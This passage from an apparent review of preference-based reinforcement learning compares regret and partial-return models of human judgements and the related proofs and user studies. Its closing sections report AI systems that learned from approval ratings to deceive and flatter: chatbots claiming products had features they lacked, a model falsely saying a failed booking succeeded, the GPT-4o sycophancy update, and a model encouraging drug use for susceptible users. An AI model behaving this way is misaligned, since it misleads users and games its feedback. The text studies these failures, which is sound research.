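Credit assignment becomes harder when two trajectories start in different states, because the preferred one may simply have had a better start. For example, one robot may start next to the customer and another at the far end of the warehouse.

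| Start | Value of the starting state under an optimal policy | Return | Return minus starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the customer | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Far end | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An evaluator who looks only at the outcome prefers the trajectory of the robot that started next to the customer, even though that robot made mistakes and the other made none. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm for comparing trajectories with different starting states. They suggested accounting for the expected value of the starting states and basing the preference on advantages.

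To see why advantages help, take a task without chance or discounting. The advantage of the action at step t is

A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

When the learner adds up the advantages along a complete trajectory, each intermediate state value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. The value of the final state is zero because nothing follows it. The sum is therefore the return minus the value of the starting state, as shown in the last column of the table.

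The learner isn't given the starting values, and estimating them would require the rewards it has to infer.

Whether different starting states matter also depends on how the learner uses the evaluator's answers. A learner that ranks policies by how often they win must start them from the same state, or from equally good states on average. A learner that adds up step rewards may need no correction if the evaluator judges the total, because it can credit the benefit of a good start to the steps the robot took there. This may help explain why Christiano and colleagues' learners improved even though their clips started in different states.

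But an evaluator may make allowances for a bad start and prefer the robot that started at the far end. A learner that assumes the evaluator compared total rewards will wrongly conclude that this robot collected more. Regret avoids this mistake by comparing each clip with the best that was possible from its starting point.

### How many comparisons guarantee a good policy

Xu and colleagues avoid unequal starts by comparing only trajectories that begin in the same state. If a simulator is available, their learner works backwards from the end of the task. It first finds the best action in every possible state at the last step. At each earlier step, it compares actions by running each one followed by the policy it has already found for the later steps. Each comparison therefore tests one action, although the evaluator sees everything that follows it.

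Their guarantee requires that, from any state, a better policy's trajectory beats a worse policy's more than half the time. The margin must also be at least proportional to the difference in expected return. This rules out circles like the one with X, Y and Z. For a task with H steps, S states and A actions, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best possible return grows as

H²SA / ε²

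apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of SA / ε².

For example, with 10 steps, 100 states, three actions and ε = 0.1 (on a scale where the best return is at most 1), the formula gives three million comparisons, and the minimum is 30,000. At three to five seconds each, three million comparisons would take 2,500 to 4,200 hours. These figures are only rough because the constants are missing, but they show why practical learners have to generalise between similar states instead of treating each one separately.

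### Are outcome labels worse than step labels?

An evaluator could instead score every step, or give each trajectory a total score. Many researchers expected total scores to be much harder to learn from, because a learner working from recordings seemed to need examples of every trajectory that a new policy might produce. If the recorded robot chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, each action at each step appears in about half of the recordings, but any particular trajectory appears in only about one in a million.

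Most earlier bounds for learning from trajectory preferences relied on this kind of coverage of whole trajectories, according to Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They prove that good coverage of individual state-action pairs is enough. Their learner finds step rewards whose sums fit the total scores, adds them to the data as if they had been recorded, and runs an ordinary algorithm on the result. The additional data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

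The parcel example shows why this is possible. Suppose the learner overestimates *a* by 1 and underestimates *b* by 1. The errors cancel when the robot takes care over both packing and driving, or over neither. But if the robot chose independently at each step, half of the recordings show care in only one step, and the predicted total for those recordings is wrong by 1. With enough recordings, the learner can detect and correct such errors.

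The result assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. It also depends on different trajectories passing through the same states. Jia and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen when a language model's state is all the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Once two texts differ, they never reach the same state again, so covering the states means covering whole trajectories. In that setting, the theorem improves little on earlier results.

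Ren and Xie calculate more precisely how much extra data a learner still needs in tasks with additive rewards. If the learner sees only total scores, the number of recorded trajectories has to grow as H⁴ in the worst case, where H is the number of steps, while the known minimum with step rewards grows as H³. For a task with 50 steps, that is a factor of 50, ignoring constants. For trajectory preferences, they prove an upper bound that also grows as H⁴, with additional constants that depend on the preference model.

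Step labels don't necessarily save the evaluator work, because H³ trajectories with H labels each also require H⁴ labels. If deciding on each label takes most of the effort, the two approaches require about the same amount of work. If watching takes most of it, step labels require less, because the evaluator watches fewer trajectories.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Because of the cancellation described above, a policy's expected sum of advantages differs from its expected return only by the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Action values don't have this property. This fits what Setlur and colleagues saw when their learner merely rephrased the question. Each rephrasing had a high action value, but its advantage would have been close to zero.

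### Comparing actions instead

If an evaluator can judge the long-term effects of single actions, the learner can skip credit assignment. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learner that first explores to find informative states, then asks for comparisons between two actions in each. The learner uses the answers to estimate advantages and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies action comparisons in already collected data, with a separate set of comparisons for each step of the task. For these comparisons, it assumes that the answers depend on Q* and that the return is a sum of step rewards.

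Action comparisons may have another advantage under the logistic model. Jia and colleagues' error bound for trajectory preferences includes the factor e²ⱽ, where V is the largest possible return. If V is 5, the factor is about 22,000. They consider this exponential growth a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. When two returns are far apart, it is hard to estimate the size of the difference, even from many answers. Action comparisons depend on the difference between two Q* values in the same state, which is often much smaller than the full range of returns.

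These benefits depend on an evaluator whose answers follow Q* and not immediate reward, apart from random inconsistency.

### When evaluators misjudge steps

Theoretical comparisons of step and outcome labels generally assume the step labels are correct. Jia and colleagues assume that the learner sees the true step rewards. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a compromise where evaluators label only every k-th step, and it describes labels for every step as the ground truth. But people may judge steps less accurately than outcomes, particularly when a step's effects appear much later.

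Random errors mainly increase the number of labels needed. As a rule of thumb, if an evaluator gives the wrong yes-or-no label with probability q, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels. The multiple is about 6 at an error rate of 30 per cent and about 50 at 43 per cent. In a 50-step task, a 43 per cent error rate in the step labels would cancel their 50-fold saving over error-free outcome labels.

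Systematic errors are worse, because more labels don't remove them. An evaluator who can't see inside the parcel may mark careful driving as a waste of time in every recording. The same person would notice a broken parcel at the end, so comparing complete trajectories could correct the mistake.

Trajectory comparisons can also contain errors. In the benchmark that Abdelkareem and colleagues describe, two leading methods performed well only when the simulated evaluator made no mistakes, and their performance fell significantly as its answers became more random.

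Training a model evaluator to judge outcomes can also reduce its errors about steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the two abilities generally improved together, with correlations between 0.78 and 1. The improvement carried over to steps more strongly in mathematics than in agent tasks. One 7-billion-parameter model quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but later in training got worse at finding the step where a solution went wrong. The paper suggests that a weaker model may learn to predict that a solution is wrong without properly checking its steps.

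## Do people compare clips by the reward inside them or by where they lead?

Dividing credit among the steps of a clip requires an assumption about what the evaluator was judging. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards inside each clip and ignore whatever follows. If people instead judge clips by where they lead, the learner divides the wrong total. Knox and colleagues built a preference model for each possibility, worked out what a learner could infer under each, and tested both models on people's answers.

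### Two ways to score a clip

The first model uses partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. The second uses regret, the expected return lost by taking the clip's actions instead of optimal ones. The loss from one action is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), its negated optimal advantage, and a clip's regret is the sum of these losses. The evaluator tends to prefer the clip with less regret, and the logistic function again turns the difference into a probability.

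If chance plays no role, an action that earns rₜ and leads from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ gives up

V\*(sₜ) − (rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁))

Adding this up along the clip again cancels the intermediate state values. But a clip can stop before the task does, so the value of its last state remains:

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

Regret therefore contains partial return, but it also takes account of how good the situation was at the start and at the end.

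In the kitchen example, the two clips both end at bedtime. The evening has a value of −5. Washing the pan has a reward of −5 and leads to a morning worth 0, so the regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Leaving it has a reward of 0 and leads to a morning worth −15, so the regret is −5 − (0 − 15) = 10. With time in units of five minutes, as before, the regret model predicts that an evaluator will prefer washing 88 per cent of the time. The partial return model predicts a preference for leaving the pan, as the earlier one-step example showed.

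Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall and can no longer avoid it, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. The scores below use invented numbers for the crash and the scrape.

| Clip | Value at the start | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
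| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second, as the regret model predicts. Regret also doesn't penalize a clip for starting in a dangerous state, because it measures each clip against the value of its own starting state.

The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The final states then have zero value and the starting states have equal value, so only the partial returns can differ.

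Chance makes regret differ from the simpler formula above. Suppose again that a housemate washes up one night in five, so leaving the pan has an expected return of −12. The table shows scores for three clips that run from the evening to the next morning, before breakfast. The middle column gives the change in expected return, which is the negative of the simpler formula.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
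|---|---|---|---|
| The person washes the pan | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| The person leaves it, and the housemate washes it | 0 | +5 | 7 |
| The person leaves it, and nobody washes it | 0 | −10 | 7 |

An evaluator who judges by the change in expected return prefers the clip of the lucky night. One who judges by regret prefers the clip with washing and rates the other two equally, because the decision was equally poor on both nights. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

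### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Suppose an evaluator follows one of these models and compares every possible pair of clips as often as necessary. The model is identifiable if the answers determine the set of optimal policies. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof relies mainly on the fact that regret is never negative and is zero only for clips whose actions are all optimal. The clips that never come out worse in a comparison are therefore the optimal ones, and together they contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward function that reproduces the answers must rank the same clips highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

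The proof holds whether or not the evaluator makes random errors. It guarantees the right behaviour in the current environment but not the right rewards. Other long-term preferences share this limit.

Partial return offers no such guarantee. In one counterexample, a safe action earns 0 and a risky action is equally likely to win or lose, with a loss earning −10. If a win earns 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if a win earns 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, an evaluator who compares partial returns without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing.

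Under the logistic model, the evaluator's error rate would distinguish the two cases, but only after a very large number of comparisons. The evaluator would mistakenly choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9.

If a win is 11, an evaluator who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one, even the risky clip that ends in a loss. That preference is informative because a learner can tell from it immediately that the risk is worth taking. It is also somewhat implausible, since many people shown a loss of 10 next to a safe 0 would surely pick the 0. Identifiability describes which answers would be most useful to a learner, but people may not give those answers.

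Partial return can also fail when nothing is random. Suppose the learner can leave a state directly, for a reward of −3, or by a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, and the direct exit is better if each has a reward of −2. In both cases, a single detour step has a higher reward than the direct exit, so comparing one-step clips by partial return can't show which route is better. Longer clips solve this problem, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar one for any fixed clip length.

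A second weakness remains even when the evaluator's errors are informative. If a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the learner reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward makes each step earn +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. But the change adds 6 to the total for every three-step clip. The difference between two such clips therefore stays the same, as do the predicted answers, and the learner can't tell from those answers whether to reach the goal or avoid it.

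The shift is harmless if every trajectory has the same length, which may be one reason researchers often make tasks last a fixed number of steps. Another remedy is to let a finished clip continue with empty steps that earn 0. A clip in which the agent reaches the goal after one step then totals −1, while one in which it wanders for three steps totals −3. Under the shifted rewards, the totals would be +1 and +3. A preference for the clip that finishes early therefore favours the original rewards. The regret model doesn't need this remedy, because adding 2 to every reward changes which actions are optimal and therefore which clips have no regret.

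The third weakness, described earlier, is that the partial returns of one-step segments give no information about the discount factor. The regret of a single step does depend on it, because Q\* includes later rewards, so the identifiability proof covers a learner that knows neither the rewards nor the discount factor.

### The delivery study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. In the instructions, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the task. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock took away $1. Participants practised on several small maps before they saw the real one, a 10-by-10 grid.

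Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

People's choices depended on where a clip led as well as on the rewards inside it. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more. The correlation was at least 0.3 in the two groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test.

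The researchers also used the logarithmic penalty described earlier to compare how well each model predicted answers held back from fitting. The last column converts the average penalty back into a probability.

| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicts the answers better, and over 1,812 answers a gap of 0.05 is considerable. But neither model predicts an individual answer well. Some of the remaining uncertainty is probably because people are indifferent between similar clips, and some may come from factors that neither model includes.

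Learning from these answers is harder with regret than with partial return, because regret depends on the optimal policy for a reward function that the learner is still estimating. Knox and colleagues avoided recomputing that policy each time the estimate changed by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how much of each reward feature, such as coins or brick squares, each policy accumulates. The learner can then quickly find the best of these policies under its current estimate and use that policy's return to approximate V\*.

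They split the preferences into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set, and computed the best policy for it. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's still had slightly higher returns in almost every case.

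Partial return reached that level using a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected solely to improve its results. They chose pairs that counter the constant-shift problem. Without this batch, the policies learned with partial return did worse than random. The result for large datasets therefore shows that partial return can work well if whoever collects the comparisons knows to include such pairs.

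The study covers one small task in which most moves cost the same. Partial returns therefore often differ little between clips, so an evaluator has few rewards to add up and more reason to look at where the van is heading. A task with large and varied rewards at every step might favour partial return. The participants had also just learned the rewards as a list of prices, which gave the researchers a ground truth for comparison. People who train a household robot have no such list and may weigh immediate and later effects differently.

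The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. The researchers deliberately made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to find, so the model did well even though people could not fully meet this assumption. They expect the assumption to hold less well where evaluators have less expertise.

### When the evaluator has the wrong map

An evaluator may look ahead and still be wrong about what will happen. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot that should reach a treasure at the right-hand end of a grid as quickly as possible. One clip shows it moving left and the other right. An evaluator who believes the left edge connects to the right edge may prefer the clip that moves left, because it looks like a shortcut.

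Suppose the edges don't connect, and the learner has the correct map. If it assumes that the evaluator compared regret using the same map, it can explain the preference only by inferring a large reward on the left, and it then pursues something the evaluator never wanted.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a third model, bootstrapped return, which adds the evaluator's own estimate of what follows to the partial return:

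score = partial return + V(end)

Here V can be any estimate, right or wrong. The learner fits the rewards and V separately, so a mistaken belief in the shortcut appears as a high V at the left edge and doesn't change the rewards. The learner can then discard V and plan with the rewards and its own map. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the rewards recovered this way match the evaluator's goals, provided the evaluator compares clips by imagining a consistent future for each one. The method also works for an evaluator who ignores the future, because V is then zero everywhere.

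This seems better suited to tasks in which people want help because they can't foresee the consequences. But the supporting experiments simulated the evaluator's choices. In the delivery study, people had just learned how the grid worked, so we can't infer much from its results about how evaluators with false beliefs would answer.

### An advantage used as a reward

If people compare clips by regret but the learner assumes they compare partial return, the sums that explain their answers are sums of optimal advantages. Knox and colleagues therefore argue that the function the learner fits to single steps is an advantage function, which it wrongly treats as a reward function.

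Using exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it amounts to the potential-based shaping described earlier, with V\* as the potential. It also makes the task easier to learn. In the kitchen, leaving the pan scores −10 immediately, so the learner doesn't have to reach the next morning to discover the consequences. In simulated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that a standard algorithm needed less experience when trained on learned advantages than on the true reward.

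Comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every advantage estimate, and the wrong constant can create the endless loops described earlier. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the learner wastes that step and another one to return. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, the two steps score 1.5 and −0.5. A learner that picks the higher score at each step still reaches the goal, but one that maximizes the sum of the scores never does, because it gains 1 from every step away and back.

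Letting finished clips continue with empty steps helps here too. In 30 grid worlds, it moved the score of the best action in each state closer to its correct value of zero, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues think methods based on partial return may have worked so well because the mistake does limited harm. But they warn that the mistake often gives the learner an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or prolonging it.

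The consequences can be much worse if the learned reward depends only on the state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task with three states that repeats forever. Suppose a robot baker waits for an order, bakes a cake, delivers it and goes back to waiting. An order arrives after 15 steps on average. After one step of baking, the robot can move on to delivery or keep baking. The reward is 0 for each step of waiting, −1 for each step of baking and 20 for delivery.

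Suppose an evaluator compares single transitions from the same state and takes the future into account. Marklund and colleagues prove that a learner assuming partial return will then learn each state's long-term value as its reward, apart from a constant. The table sets that constant so that waiting scores 0.

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Baking | −1 | 16.8 |
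| Delivering | 20 | 18.9 |

A full round takes 17 steps on average. Under the learned rewards, completing rounds earns about 2.1 per step, while baking without ever delivering earns 16.8. The robot therefore bakes forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Completing rounds would have earned a true reward of about 1.1 per step.

A small error can be enough if deliveries are rare. Suppose an order arrives once in 100 steps, and the learned rewards are right except that baking scores 1 instead of −1. Endless baking then earns 1 per step, compared with about 0.2 for completing rounds.

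This doesn't contradict the finding that advantages are mostly harmless. An advantage belongs to an action, so a learner with exact advantages would score continued baking at about −2.1 and moving on to delivery at 0. A reward for states alone can't separate these two actions. It can only mark baking as a promising state, as in the earlier example of the robot that holds a drawer almost open. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in real tasks where the final reward is rarely available and it is easy to stay in a promising state that has negative reward. They have proved the result only for the three-state task.

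### Learning the policy directly

If comparisons reflect regret, the learner may not need a reward function at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, fit a policy to the comparisons directly. They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the policy also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a weight α. In that setting, an action's optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which the optimal policy takes it:

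A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

They replace the advantage in the regret model with the right-hand side, so each clip's score is the discounted sum of these logarithms.

Suppose the current policy would take the two actions in one clip with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two in another clip with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. With α = 1 and no discounting, the model multiplies the probabilities to get 0.4 for the first clip and 0.1 for the second. It predicts the evaluator will prefer the first clip 80 per cent of the time, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the evaluator prefers it more often than that, training makes the first clip's actions more likely relative to the second's.

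This also removes the arbitrary constant. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so the learner can't raise every action's score by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from the regret model. With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has recorded.

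On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched earlier ones that used reinforcement learning. It ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better than the earlier methods on five of six tasks. But a program made these comparisons, so the results don't show that people's answers would work as well. The method also doesn't learn a reward function, so the learner has nothing to plan with if the environment changes.

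### Regret under the policy that made the clip

Optimal advantages assume that someone behaves optimally after the recorded action. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should instead depend on the policy that produced the clip. If that policy is π, the regret of a step is

V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

The difference matters for the person who always goes out for breakfast.

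| Evening action | Regret if the person then behaves optimally | Regret if the person then goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the pan | 0 | 20 |
| Leave the pan | 10 | 15 |

Suppose some recordings show this person and others show someone who cooks at home. An evaluator who considers each person's habits prefers leaving the pan in the first set and washing it in the second. Without labels for who is in each recording, the learner gets contradictory answers about the same evening. According to Cho and colleagues, it may attribute the contradiction to chance in the environment. Labeling each clip with the policy that produced it lets the learner account for both answers.

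They tested this on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with clips from policies that succeeded 20 or 50 per cent of the time. With one comparison per clip, their method succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 40 per cent for contrastive preference learning. A method that first learns a reward function reached 58 per cent and beat contrastive preference learning on all six tasks, even though a program had labelled the clips by estimated regret, which is what contrastive preference learning assumes. So using a preference model that better matched how the labels were made didn't guarantee a better policy. The labels may have been noisier than those in the original tests of contrastive preference learning, which could partly explain its poor results.

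If nobody recorded the policies, the learner can treat each clip as if it came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This worked nearly as well as knowing the actual policies when the clips came from similar policies, but much worse when they came from different ones. These tests don't show whether human evaluators consider how the recorded robot usually behaves.

### Getting people to follow a model

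Developers can try to get people to answer the way their preference model assumes, instead of looking for the model that describes people best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several ways of doing this, mostly in the same delivery task. They showed one group of participants the partial return or regret of each clip, taught another group to work out one of these scores and use it, and changed only the question for a third group.

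The table gives the share of answers that matched the target model's prediction, with and without the intervention.

| Intervention | Target | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule, then changing the task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
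| Teaching the rule, then changing the task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording the question in a task with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Rewording the question in a task with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The figures without an intervention are evidence of what people do by default. In the three experiments that involved no chance and asked "Which path do you prefer?", regret predicted 69 to 73 per cent of the answers and partial return predicted 54 to 60 per cent. One of these experiments used a different task, in which a spaceship crosses an asteroid field, so the earlier finding now extends to a second set of rewards, though still in a small grid.

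Showing people the score had a large effect, but it requires knowing the true reward, which the learning algorithm is supposed to find out. Teaching a rule is more practical if people can practise on a task with known rewards and then apply the rule elsewhere. This worked for partial return but not for regret, possibly because the regret lesson was too tiring. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had learned the regret rule rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned partial return. They were also less confident that they could work out the score, yet they agreed more with their rule (6.6 compared with 4.8). People seem to find regret more sensible than partial return but harder to calculate, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching them to estimate it by intuition.

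Changing the question people are asked is the easiest intervention to use when nobody knows the true reward. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not clearly change agreement with regret, which was already fairly high.

In the task with chance, where some squares sent the van to a random tunnel exit, the researchers also tried the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped it would make people consider where the van ended up. It did not significantly affect agreement with the change in expected return. On a measure that also accounts for how confident each prediction is, it instead moved answers significantly closer to the regret model. Developers therefore can't assume that a question will have the effect its wording suggests.

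Better agreement with a model usually led to better learned rewards. The exception was the delivery task, where people taught the partial return rule followed it but the resulting policies were often poor. The researchers had chosen most of the clips at random and suspected that the constant-shift problem was the cause. The results improved when they added 50 program-labelled pairs in which one clip reached the goal early and the other didn't finish. The learner needs comparisons like these even when evaluators answer exactly as it assumes.

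Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, so one unusual participant would supply about a tenth of a group's answers. The researchers also removed 19 of 49 people from the first teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment, mostly because those participants had not understood the task well enough. Developers who don't know the true reward would find it harder to screen evaluators this way.

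Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different models. A learner can infer from judgements of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from judgements of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake. Using both requires knowing which question each evaluator was answering.

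## What goes wrong when people rate a language model's reply before its consequences show?

Evaluators of language models usually choose between two replies to the same message before anyone has acted on either. Whether their choice covers everything that matters depends on what counts as a step.

### One reply at two levels

A reply is a whole trajectory if each step is a token, but a single action if each step is a turn. At the token level, the evaluator can read the entire trajectory and nothing follows it, so a choice between two replies is a sound trajectory preference and requires no foresight.

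At the turn level, the next state depends on what the user writes back. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use one formalism for both tokens and turns, but note that between turns, unlike between tokens, a person adds text that the model doesn't control. An evaluator who judges the reply as it stands therefore reports only its immediate reward. To report its action value, they would have to predict the user's answer and how the model would then respond.

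*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the higher-rated reply led to the worse result. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote the code immediately and, without asking, made it convert everything to lower case and remove common words. Another model first asked what the user needed. A language model rated the finished code as more helpful than the questions. But the code didn't do what the user wanted, and it was still wrong after the user's corrections. The conversation that began with questions produced code that passed every test.

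Lang and colleagues argue that an evaluator can hardly tell which of two such replies is better without seeing how the user reacts. An evaluator can also underrate a good action. For example, a seller who asks for a very high price may seem to be making a mistake, even though the price is part of a good bargaining strategy.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how far immediate ratings can differ from results. In their main task, a shop's chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wants the cheapest product that has it. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays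 $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

A larger language model played the customers and the evaluators. In the standard version, the evaluator compared the service of two shops at the end of the conversation. In the version with hindsight, the procedure had an extra step:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A world model, here a language model that predicts outcomes, generates what the customer then finds out, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
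3. The evaluator compares the two shops with this knowledge.
4. The chatbot trains on the comparisons in the usual way.

The table shows the results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training signal | Satisfaction after the conversation | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate comparison | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from a large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from the chatbot's own underlying model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

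Training on immediate comparisons produced almost perfect satisfaction and mostly bad purchases, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

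| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate comparisons | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The ratings people gave before the outcome did not show that one chatbot was much worse. People only tested the chatbots, and the larger model made all the training comparisons. To check the model as a substitute for human raters, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the model.

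The customers judged the service by what they expected from the product, so they weren't short-sighted, but the chatbot had shaped that expectation. In Marklund and Van Roy's grid, the evaluator simply had a wrong map, whereas here the learner itself gives the evaluator false expectations and earns higher ratings by doing so.

Liang and colleagues describe this with two values. The foresight value is the utility a person expects given their beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a world model that isn't given the chatbot's reply. A false claim about a television raises the foresight value but leaves the hindsight value unchanged, so training on the hindsight value doesn't reward the claim. This holds even if the world model makes mistakes, although the chatbot may still learn to give advice that scores well because of those mistakes.

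The evaluator doesn't have to see the whole future. After N steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the difference between two options by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 without hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.1 after 43.

Customers who learn how their purchase turned out can still misjudge the chatbot's advice, because they don't find out about the products they didn't buy. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a suitable $950 model, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer would have been satisfied even after unpacking the dishwasher.

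### The GPT-4o update and users' approval

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

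In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also suspects that the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. The company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about them than a controlled experiment would be.

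One OpenAI update shows why short-term feedback is a poor check on a model trained with it. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and got good results from their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The test relied on much the same kind of judgement as the update's new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal what that signal missed.

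In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the effect of approval alone by repeatedly training models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

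In Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent most users, but the 2 per cent result suggests that a small minority may be enough for a model to learn this behaviour.

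In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate fell below average where users had acted on the advice and regretted it.

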